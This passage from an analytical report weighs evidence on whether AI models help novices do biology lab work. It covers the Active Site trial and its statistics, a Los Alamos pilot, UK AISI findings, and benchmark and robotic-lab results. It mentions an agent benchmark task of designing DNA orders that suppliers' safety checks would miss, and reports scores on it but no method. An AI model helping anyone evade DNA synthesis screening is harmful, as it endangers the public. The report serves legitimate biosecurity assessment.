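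Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. At every step except the last one in DNA assembly, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI. (Active Site counts 16 steps out of 17 in its own summary, with the same exception.) This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has usually completed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. Some early steps also required little skill, such as starting the task or requesting materials, whether or not they were the right ones. In DNA assembly, people with AI submitted their first request sooner, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates.

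A separate analysis of how far each person got put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96% for each task. The trial was too short to show whether people who got further might eventually succeed if they carried on after eight weeks, or whether AI mainly removes the hesitation at the start and people then get stuck at the same hard steps as everyone else.

### Why the trial could have missed a doubling

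The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. When success is rare, power depends heavily on how many people succeed, and Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes than they saw. From pilot work, they estimated that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

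The planners expected 53% of people without AI to succeed in growing cells, and 55% did. But they expected 58.5% of the internet group to assemble the DNA, and only 18% did. They expected 42% to produce the virus, and 12% did. The internet group therefore had five successes instead of about fourteen, which explains the 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. (When success is this rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the success rate.) The chance of detecting a tripling was 73%. By the planners' standard, a trial would need roughly 350 people per group to detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

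Even an underpowered trial can make large effects very unlikely, and a short calculation shows how large they must be. Suppose each of the 77 people with AI has the same chance *p* of completing the core tasks. The probability that exactly *k* of them succeed is

C(77, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(77 − *k*),

where C(77, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 77. Adding up the results for *k* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives the chance of four or fewer successes.

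| True success rate with AI | Successes expected among 77 | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (the rate observed without AI) | 5 | 42% |
| 13% (about double) | 10 | 2.2% |
| 20% (about triple) | 15 | 0.02% |
| 27% (specialists' and superforecasters' prediction) | 21 | about 1 in a million |
| 40.4% (the planners' estimate) | 31 | about 1.5 in a trillion |

If the true rate had been 27%, the result would have been nearly impossible. Even a rate of 13% looks doubtful, since it would produce so few successes only about one time in 45. However, the trial did not rule out a doubling, because the published interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

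The table treats the internet group's true success rate as known, but five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from just under 3% to a little over 14%. Suppose AI doubles the true rate, from 4% to 8%. Four or fewer successes in the AI group would then occur about one time in four, and five or more in the internet group about one time in five. The chance of both is roughly one in twenty, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. The published interval allows for chance in both groups, so it includes a doubling, though towards its upper end.

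The planners' two figures imply that AI would roughly double the success rate, as do the survey forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial contradicts these rates but does not clearly contradict the ratio between them. Much of the planners' and forecasters' error was underestimating how hard the tasks would be for novices, with or without AI.

The trial is more informative about the absolute gain. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI. So under the trial's conditions, AI very probably helped no more than about seven extra novices in a hundred complete the core tasks. The planners had expected about 22 extra. A gain of about seven in a hundred remains possible, and it would still be a lot if many people were trying.

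### Reasoning models in a chat window

The participants used some of the strongest models on sale in the summer of 2025, including the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was added on 7 August, about two weeks before the end of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The weak result therefore comes from 2025 models rather than the chatbots of 2023. Hong and colleagues chose the three companies because their models did best on written tests of biology.

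Participants typed questions to the models, sometimes uploaded photographs, and did all the work by hand. The trial did not test AI agents that run biological software, or laboratories where robots carry out experiments. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what happens when developers build further tools on top of the models. They mention newer systems specialised in biology that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the models' weak points in the trial.

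The participants may also not have got the most out of the models. On average they sent 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used AI at all, and 40% never uploaded an image. Righetti, writing for METR, notes that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. If lack of skill were the main problem, one might expect the heaviest users to do best. Growing cells was the only task with enough successes to check this, and heavier users were not clearly more successful at it. The estimate favoured them, but its interval included both a large benefit and a moderate disadvantage.

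Between the second week and the last, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Opinions are weak evidence of what helped, but these suggest that people who have not used AI in the laboratory rate its value there more highly than people who have.

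### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use only the internet. The other five also had OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and the team encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode, which searches the web at length before answering. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could start again once.

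At the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Romero-Severson and colleagues had defined success as detecting the protein, and a laboratory test confirmed it for only three people with AI and two without.

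A staff specialist also helped participants who were stuck, for example by advising them on writing another prompt, so that everyone would get through as much of the experiment as possible. That was sensible in a pilot meant to find out how to run such studies, but it probably narrowed the gap by helping people who would otherwise have failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that their results are consistent with uplift and that the study was too small to establish it, but the results are just as consistent with no uplift.

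They advise choosing a task that few or none of the people without AI can complete, because a task that most of them can complete leaves little room for AI to make a difference. The Active Site trial came close to doing this, and its results show the drawback. If hardly anyone succeeds without AI, and AI helps only a little, hardly anyone succeeds with it either, and the comparison rests on a handful of people. Very hard tasks are good for detecting an AI system that transforms what novices can do, but to measure a moderate effect, researchers need either tasks that a fair number of novices can finish or many more participants.

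Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical significance at all. They argue that people differ so much in aptitude and motivation that researchers learn more from watching closely how participants use AI and where they go wrong. Their own observations lend this some support. In an early version of the study, participants could talk to the model and show it their workbench on camera. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, and participants found the video and voice distracting. With o1 this problem seemed to disappear, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed them down. Close observation can show why AI helps or fails to help, but measuring how much it helps requires comparing large groups, and variation between people is a reason to make those groups larger.

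### The British government's findings

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems, published findings that seem more alarming. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. The interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. AISI also reports that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a language model.

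Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the first finding as AI making non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol, which confuses odds with probability. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which correspond to a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the original rate. If the starting rate were 5%, the rate with AI would be about 20%, or four times as high. AISI does not give the success rates beside the odds ratio, so readers cannot tell from it how many times more likely success became.

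The figure of 4.7 concerns what people wrote, though Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory. AISI did test some AI-written protocols in a laboratory, to check whether its written scoring system was sound. The 4.7 figure is therefore comparable to the 4.16-fold odds that Zhang and colleagues found for computer tasks. The two teams used different participants and questions but got similar figures for written work, which makes both more believable.

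The claim about laboratory work is harder to judge because AISI gives no numbers for these studies and mentions no comparison group in its discussion of biology. AISI says that it hopes to publish more of this research, and that it withholds the details of high-risk test tasks to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to keep the tasks secret, but the institute could still publish how many people took part, how many succeeded, and how many succeeded without AI.

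The claim, as stated, does not conflict with the Active Site trial, in which similar shares of novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with and without AI. Novices can succeed with AI even if it does not raise their success rate. The two would conflict only if the institute had compared novices with and without AI and found a large difference. Even then, easier tasks, longer training or a better model might explain the conflict.

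The findings seem to differ on whether novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. AISI found that they were, whereas Hong and colleagues found no clear link. Neither finding shows what effect using AI more would have. Determined people may ask more questions and work harder at everything else, which would produce a link even if the answers were useless. People in difficulty may also ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

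The institute's tests of the models themselves help explain why both kinds of result can be true. In mid-2024 a model first outscored human experts on AISI's questions about failed experiments. By 2025 the best systems scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who got 44%. Models began to write workable protocols in late 2024, and by mid-2025 they were also better than experts at advising on photographs of laboratory problems. But models had trouble designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. They could find the right sequences in online databases but sometimes failed to join them in the correct order. DNA assembly was also the one task in the Active Site trial at which people with AI did slightly worse than people without it. This overlap fits the idea that AI help in mid-2025 was good on average but poor at particular steps, though it does not prove a common cause.

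### No trial with newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used models released that year. There also seems to be no published trial comparing trained biologists' laboratory work with and without AI, although biologists may be better able than novices to use good advice and reject bad advice.

Part of the reason is the effort involved. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Much of that time went into designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. A repeat should be quicker because the tasks now exist. Most of the costs do not depend on how many models the participants can use.

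Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. Its planners now have a much better idea of how novices perform without AI than they did the first time. With the same tasks and the same number of people, they would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a tripling in the odds of completing the core tasks with newer models, but would probably miss a doubling.

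## Whether wrong advice or unskilled hands explain the laboratory result

The null result of the Active Site trial may already be out of date if the novices failed because of wrong advice, but it could stay relevant for several generations of models if they failed because they lacked practical skill.

Wrong advice and inexperience also explain different parts of the result. Few people succeeded in either group, which Active Site attributes to hard tasks, limited time and inexperience. But inexperience alone doesn't explain why people with AI did no better than people without it. Suppose four in ten people with a correct plan can carry it out, whether or not they use AI. If AI doubled the share of people with a correct plan, it would also double the share who succeed. Inexperience would make the doubling harder to detect, because fewer people would succeed, but it would not cancel it. AI would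 make no difference only if it gave people no better plans than the internet does, either because its advice is poor or because a good plan is easy to find without it.

### Recounting the failures in the DNA task

In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at RAND and at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants had done and when. They also analysed the AI group's conversations with the models. They began with a part of the DNA task that people solve entirely at a computer. Participants had the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and had to work out which pieces would form each of two target products, and by what method. Everything later in the task depended on this choice, and models should have been good at it if people gave them enough context. The participants' notebooks also recorded which pieces they had used.

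Many of the people with AI who ordered the correct DNA also ordered other pieces and then used the wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues scored people by what they used in their last attempt. The original analysis relied on orders, which suggested that hardly anyone had failed by choosing the wrong materials. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Since only 12 people finished the task, the other 44 seemed to have known what to use and then failed at the bench.

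| Outcome of the DNA task in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but did not finish | 17 |
| Finished | 12 |

Thirty-one people failed with a plan that could not have worked, and 17 failed with a workable one. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original count had implied a success rate of only 21% for the lab work.

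Rodriguez and colleagues say that the true rate "could be as high as 41%", because nobody knows whether people with the wrong plan would have failed anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able. If the 31 who chose the wrong plan had started with a workable one and succeeded as often as the others, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, or 32%. If they had succeeded half as often, the figure would be 24%. In the internet group, 18% finished. On these assumptions, correct advice would have made people with AI between 1.3 and 1.75 times as likely to finish as people without it. That is a moderate gain, and even at the higher rate, two thirds of the AI group would not have finished.

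Finishing was also a strict standard, since both products had to be free of errors. Hong and colleagues report that 22 people with AI and 18 without it made at least one product that was correct or nearly correct. Some of the people counted as not finishing were therefore probably close to finishing.

The recount doesn't show whether the wrong plans came from wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models often advised people incorrectly, but a notebook entry doesn't prove that a model recommended the piece of DNA in question. The person may have misread a correct answer or never asked. The counts in the table also cover only the AI group, and explaining why that group did no better than the other would take the same counts for both. By the looser standard of the original analysis, the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, which is consistent with the models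 having helped little with this choice.

Participants could also have caught their mistakes by having their products sequenced, with results available within a day. Even so, 27 people were still using the wrong pieces in their last attempt. A trained biologist would probably have realised from the sequencing results that the choice was wrong. These novices lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad plan, which is different from manual skill, and a model's occasional correct answer would not replace it. This weakness matters less if a model is nearly always right, but it may matter just as much if the model is right only somewhat more often.

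### Better answers from newer models

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the older models' consequential mistakes, such as recommending the wrong pieces and the wrong method in the DNA task. The older models also handled low-quality prompts much worse. This may matter more than the individual mistakes, because a novice often doesn't know which details a model needs. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials with better models could find greater uplift.

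Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI safety test what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. Comparing old and new models on novices' problems measures how accurate their advice is. This is more informative than an exam written by experts, because real novices leave out context and use the wrong words. The comparison supports the claim that wrong advice has become a weaker cause of failure since the trial, but it can't show that the novices would have followed the better advice, carried it out properly and succeeded.

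Replaying old conversations has other limits. A novice who receives a different answer will ask a different next question, so the recorded questions soon stop fitting the conversation. Checking whether new models avoid old mistakes also misses any new mistakes they make. Both problems get worse as tasks get longer, and the trial's tasks lasted for weeks.

Research on long conversations suggests that newer models may still have trouble with the way novices ask for help. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes tests in which Philippe Laban and his team gave models information either all at once or over several messages. Spreading it out lowered performance by up to 39% in earlier models and by up to 33% in models from GPT-5 onwards. The tests used simulated users and covered work such as programming, mathematics and summarising, so the figures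 may not apply to laboratory advice. Laban suspects that the losses could be worse with real people.

RAND found a similar problem in biology. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on choosing and operating specialised software. According to the summary in *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026), many agents were right about 80% of the time when asked directly which tool performed a stated function, but all were less accurate when the same question came up within a realistic biological task.

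The trial is the clearest evidence against relying on tests with well-posed questions. METR notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants who could consult o3 still chose the wrong DNA. Scores have since risen, and SecureBio reports that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52% on the VCT, higher than every expert who took it. But the finding that newer models cope better with poor prompts is more relevant to novices than these higher scores.

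### How the participants used AI

Hong and colleagues report that participants' use of the models over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). People with AI searched the web less than the internet group, but they still watched many videos. They got step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get usable help with the DNA task, in which the model had to analyse sequences.

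The lack of a clear link between heavier AI use and success comes only from growing cells, the task on which the models' advice was most useful. In that task, a one-standard-deviation increase in use went with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). This result therefore doesn't show that the models had little to offer, and it is no evidence on whether heavy users received more bad advice on the DNA task or could have gotten better answers by asking differently.

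Photographs might have helped the AI group make up for their inexperience, since they are one of the few ways to show a chatbot what a person is actually doing at the bench, but 40% of the group never uploaded an image. That figure covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. The true share may be lower, because the records for Anthropic's models, which produced about a quarter of all the text, did not include uploaded files. Uploading more images was not associated with greater success at growing cells (an odds ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52). Mid-2025 models may have been poor at judging photographs from novices, or people may have sent photographs mainly when they were already in trouble.

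Both groups rated YouTube highly, and Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstration conveys sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than text does. Participants who searched YouTube more did somewhat better at growing cells, although chance could explain the link (p = 0.074). If people needed video, better written answers will help less than the transcript analysis implies. But the same evidence weakens the idea that novices need a teacher beside them, since people learned some of these skills from recordings.

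### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Olvera starts with the most basic operation in biology, moving liquid from one container to another. A written protocol may call for gentle handling, but how gentle depends on the material and the equipment, and a novice who gets it wrong ruins the sample without knowing why. Experienced workers also notice when a solution looks wrong or a culture smells contaminated. Olvera argues that people learn this judgement by failing repeatedly under the guidance of someone with years of experience, as they do in plumbing and surgery.

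Olvera's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from a rooftop but harmed nobody, because its strain was not virulent enough and its preparation was unsuitable in several other ways. The example is good evidence that money and general scientific training aren't enough, but weaker evidence that the cult failed for lack of skilled hands. Much of what Olvera says it needed was knowledge of what to check before going further, and an experienced adviser could have explained some of that.

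Jia and colleagues draw on a distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as muscle memory. Communal knowledge belongs to a group of people who work together. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. A better model could supply much of the weak kind, but much less of the somatic kind. The trial cannot test how important communal knowledge is, because every participant worked alone.

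Jia and colleagues focus less on why a skill is hard to explain than on how long it takes to learn. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM (a competition in engineering living organisms), and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that basic skills are common. They are weaker evidence against Olvera, because most students have teachers and so learn by something like apprenticeship. The trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher.

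| Skill | Learning time, according to Jia and colleagues | Closest evidence from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Half of the internet group passed the liquid-measuring test within about three days |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months | Half of the internet group had grown cells successfully after about 45 days, and half of the AI group after about 31 |
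| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | 27 people with AI were still using the wrong DNA in their last attempt |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years | None |
| Diagnosing unfamiliar failures | Years | None |

The trial's results on manual techniques favour Jia and colleagues' view. Olvera writes that students sometimes try more than 50 times before they can transfer liquid correctly. Trial participants typically needed eight attempts without AI and five with it. But they were measuring a simple dye, so the test required accuracy but no skill in handling fragile material.

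The results for growing cells are harder to reconcile with Olvera's view. The task requires keeping out contamination and judging the health of cells by eye, yet more than half of the novices succeeded without AI or a teacher. Hong and colleagues describe this success rate as much higher than anticipated and say it challenges the assumption that the task depends on mentorship. The study's planners had expected about this rate, so it would mainly surprise people who hold that assumption. However, the novices had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas Olvera has in mind somebody in a garage or an improvised workspace. Also, 45% of the internet group never succeeded in eight weeks, which fits her remark that a beginner's cultures may fail for weeks without the beginner understanding why.

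The participants' backgrounds weakly support the same conclusion as the overall success rate. People with more prior experience of biology were no more likely to grow cells successfully, but those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of doing so. Reasoning ability seems to have mattered more than prior experience. However, the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work, so it could not measure the effect of years of practice.

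Comparing the laboratory result with the planners' assumptions tests the two explanations more directly. Before the trial, the planners assumed that AI would help least with growing cells and most with assembling DNA.

| Task | Gain from AI assumed by the planners | Gain observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 5 points | 14 points | −2 to 28 |
| Assembling DNA | 27 points | −3 points | −15 to 9 |
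| Producing a harmless virus | 21 points | 6 points | −5 to 18 |

Novices gained the most from AI on growing cells, where the models gave usable instructions, and gained nothing on the DNA task, where the models often chose the wrong materials. If unskilled hands were the main limit on AI's help to novices, the gain should have been smallest for growing cells. The interval for growing cells is wide enough to include the planners' figure, but the interval for DNA is far below it. Wrong advice therefore better explains the lack of gain on the DNA task. The virus task is harder to interpret, because only people who had kept cells alive could attempt it.

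The DNA task also counts against Olvera's central claim that finding instructions isn't the hard part, since more than half of the people with AI who requested materials ended with an unworkable plan. But the organisers deliberately made this part difficult by withholding instructions and including unneeded pieces of DNA. Someone following a published protocol might have less trouble choosing materials, and a larger share of their trouble might come in the lab work.

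Practical skill still limits how much correct advice can achieve, as 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not finish. Olvera herself says that none of these difficulties is permanent, because automated equipment can take over some of the skilled work and AI systems can comment on video of someone at the bench. But she adds that existing automated laboratories serve particular projects and need experts to calibrate them for each new procedure. The trial used harmless substitutes, so it could not test the claim by Jia and colleagues that basic skills are enough for the simplest routes to harm. Their essay and the transcript analysis share an author, Nelly Mak, and an institution, so neither independently supports the other.

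A future trial could separate the effects of wrong advice and lack of skill by giving a third group a correct written plan but no AI. If that group did much better than people with the internet alone, knowledge would be the main obstacle, and models that give correct advice should help. If it did no better, novices would mainly need practice.

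## Capability trends in benchmarks, agents and automated laboratories

Without a laboratory trial of 2026 models, estimates of how much they would help novices depend on tests of the models themselves. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. A developer can run a benchmark on every new model without volunteers or a laboratory, which is useful because new models appear often. By spring 2026 OpenAI was releasing a new version of GPT-5 about every six weeks, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review of AI and biology by an American security non-profit.

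### How a trend argument is built

An argument from capability trends takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure of ability, such as the score on a benchmark.
2. Fit a line or curve to the scores of successive models.
3. Extend the curve to a future model.
4. Translate the projected score into help for a real person with a real task.

Each step can go wrong, starting with the choice of measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in laboratories, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8% on it and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 66.7%. On BixBench3, which the research company Edison Scientific uses to compare models' data analyses with those in published studies, the same two models scored 48.0% and 49.2%.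 Progress between the two models therefore looks large or very small depending on which benchmark is chosen.

Two scores are also too few to determine the shape of a trend. The BioBasicsBench scores fit a straight line, on which each new model gains 22.9 points, just as well as they fit a curve on which each new model multiplies the odds of success by 2.57.

| Way of extending the scores | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Next model (projected) | The one after (projected) |
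|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain in points | 43.8% | 66.7% | 90% | 113% |
| Same growth in odds | 43.8% | 66.7% | 84% | 93% |

The straight line soon passes 100%, which is impossible. The second curve never does, but extending it still assumes that whatever produced the last improvement will produce the next. More scores would help only if testers obtained them in the same way, and they often don't. Some leave out questions a model refuses to answer, while others count refusals as failures. If refusals count as failures, a model could become more capable but score lower because its safeguards had become stricter.

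Uplift ratios also have ceilings. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that people with the internet alone scored 25% in Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4. If the highest possible score was 100%, no model could have shown more than a fourfold uplift, yet Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was fivefold. Anthropic did not state the highest possible score, so readers cannot tell whether the threshold was attainable. A time horizon has no such ceiling because it is measured in hours.

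The fourth step has the least evidence behind it, because a benchmark leaves out the person who has to use the model's advice.

### Scores on the VCT and other written tests

The trend argument's best-known evidence in biology is the VCT. SecureBio wrote its questions so that people could not simply look up the answers, and many depend on practical judgement. Expert virologists could use the internet and received questions from their own specialties, but averaged only 22.1%. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of reasoning models in science, reports a score of 43.8% for OpenAI's o3. The table also includes novices' scores from the study by Zhang and colleagues, and the later score that SecureBio reported for an unreleased OpenAI model.

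| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet alone | Sample of 60 | 5% |
| Expert virologists | Original test, own specialties | 22.1% |
| Novices with several 2025 models | Sample of 60 | 28% |
| OpenAI's o3, spring 2025 | Original test | 43.8% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, later | VCT | 52% |
| Expert virologists | 107 text-only questions from the July 2026 version | 21.1% |

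By the spring of 2025, o3 was scoring about twice as high as the average expert, but it still got more than half of the questions wrong. Models' scores have risen since. Novices who could consult o3 and other models scored well below o3 alone, though on a smaller sample of questions. A forecast of what novices could do with a chatbot would therefore have started too high if it was projected from o3's score.

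The series is also hard to extend beyond 52% because the new version of the VCT has different questions. Reflection describes its model Beam as among the best on the new version's text-only questions. It also tested Beam on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, on which a score of 31% is better than the median expert's. Beam came first, but only one percentage point separated the top five models. The leading developers' models may be similarly skilled, or the test may no longer distinguish between them. Progress has not obviously stopped, since SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this model outscored every earlier one on three of four knowledge tests.

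By mid-2025, models had saturated most other public biology benchmarks, meaning that the best scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. According to Ho and Berg, models were mostly below experts on these tests in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later. *Reasoning4Sciences* cites a comparison of 27 models in which several matched or exceeded experts on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

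The saturated tests were easier and less relevant than the VCT. Ho and Berg compare many of WMDP's questions to a science quiz. In another test, ProtocolQA, models look for errors that the designers inserted into public protocols, although a real attacker could read the correct version. High scores on such tests show that models know a great deal of biology, but are weak evidence of how well they would help with a failing experiment.

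### Agents that design DNA and program robots

AI agents can do part of the work themselves, so their users have less advice to misunderstand. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents with software tools on three tasks, and recorded up to ten attempts at each task variation. For comparison, hired experts who could program and had doctorates or equivalent experience spent up to five hours on each task, without AI. Answers that met some of the criteria earned partial credit.

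| Task | Experts' average | Agents' averages | Agents with a reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA that will join correctly | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Designing DNA orders that suppliers' safety checks would miss | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |
| Writing a program for a robot to join DNA | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |

Liu and colleagues write that every agent outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For the second task, this claim can cover only four of the eight agents, because the other four refused all or nearly all of the questions. Some agents also refused more than half of the questions in the first task, which makes their scores on it less reliable. The agents were weakest on the second task, for which nobody has published a method, while they could draw on well-documented procedures for the other two.

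The experts' scores probably understate what biologists can do. Only 9 to 13 people attempted each task, and some made programming errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA by hand or with dedicated software instead of writing code. The results are good evidence that agents can do this work at a computer, but weaker evidence that they do it better than experts using their usual tools.

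The team also tested the robot programs in a real laboratory. A human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions from a commercial DNA-assembly kit, photographs of the robot's work surface, and a list of what each container held. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the robot's software rejected a program, the assistant passed the error message back, and the model usually fixed the problem on the next attempt. Sequencing confirmed that the robot joined the DNA correctly in all three experiments.

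Most novices with AI failed the DNA task in Active Site's trial, although the models they used were from the same generation as o4-mini-high. The robot removed the need for steady hands, but the assistant also supplied the right DNA and the instructions for joining it, which removed the choice that many of the novices had failed to get right. Three successes show that the whole arrangement can work, but they don't show how often it would work with a novice in charge.

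The design task is closer to the novices' problem, and its results suggest that both tools and newer models matter. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released before the trial began, scored 0.96 on the task when it could write and run code. A model may get a sequence wrong in a chat window that it would get right if it could check its work with software.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

A larger project connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston, run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to produce a fluorescent protein more cheaply using the machinery of cells without the living cells. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes more than 36,000 experiments in six rounds over six months. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, the robots made and tested them, and the results went back to the model. The cost fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the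 $698 that a team led by Michael Jewett had reported.

People contributed much of this result. Staff from Ginkgo and OpenAI chose the problem, the goal and the limits on GPT-5's work. Software checked that the robots could carry out GPT-5's designs. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the Jewett group's paper. The team also improved the DNA and the cell extract in that round. Since all of these changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

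The comparison with Jewett's team also does not separate the quality of the ideas from the number of attempts, because the GPT-5 project tested over 29,000 different mixtures and the earlier work tested 1,231. Jewett called the GPT-5 project's recipe "broadly similar" to his own. A fairer test of the model would have given human scientists, or an ordinary search program, the same robots and number of attempts.

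GPT-5 nevertheless did more than follow instructions. Before it could read Jewett's paper, it proposed replacing an expensive ingredient with the cheaper one that had been central to his savings. Only two of the 480 plates of experiments it designed had fundamental flaws. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said the team had not known beforehand whether GPT-5 could design such a reaction.

Other projects show the same division of labour. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes made a DNA-cloning procedure 79 times as efficient, although this does not mean that 79 times as many people could carry it out. In late 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon worked with a robotic chemistry laboratory built by Molecule.one. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese news report, the system proposed a research idea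 and a detailed plan within three days. The first 384 experiments largely failed because two starting materials reacted with each other, which neither the system nor the researchers had foreseen. Human chemists found the cause. After the system replanned the work, 37 of 96 reactions succeeded.

### What the newest models still get wrong

Some of the newest benchmarks use records of real laboratory work, which are messier than exam questions. BioBasicsBench includes microscope images, instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies. DeepTech深科技 reports that in one task GPT-6 Astra recognised two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In another task, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautions that the model's higher overall score does not make its judgement reliable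 in a laboratory.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested a harder skill, deciding what to do next. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA.) They took 20 decisions from the records of drug and genomics laboratories, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and compared the agents' answers with the laboratories' decisions. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Agents were fairly good at saying what a measurement was, but much worse at choosing between options. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

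The models often had the knowledge they needed. Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each, which pointed to evidence without giving the answer. GPT-6 Astra then made all five decisions correctly on its only try at each. An experienced biologist could supply such hints, but a novice would not know which evidence to point to, so experts may currently gain more from these agents. The result also gives the trend argument some support, because a developer might improve scores quickly by training models to use what they already know. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed.

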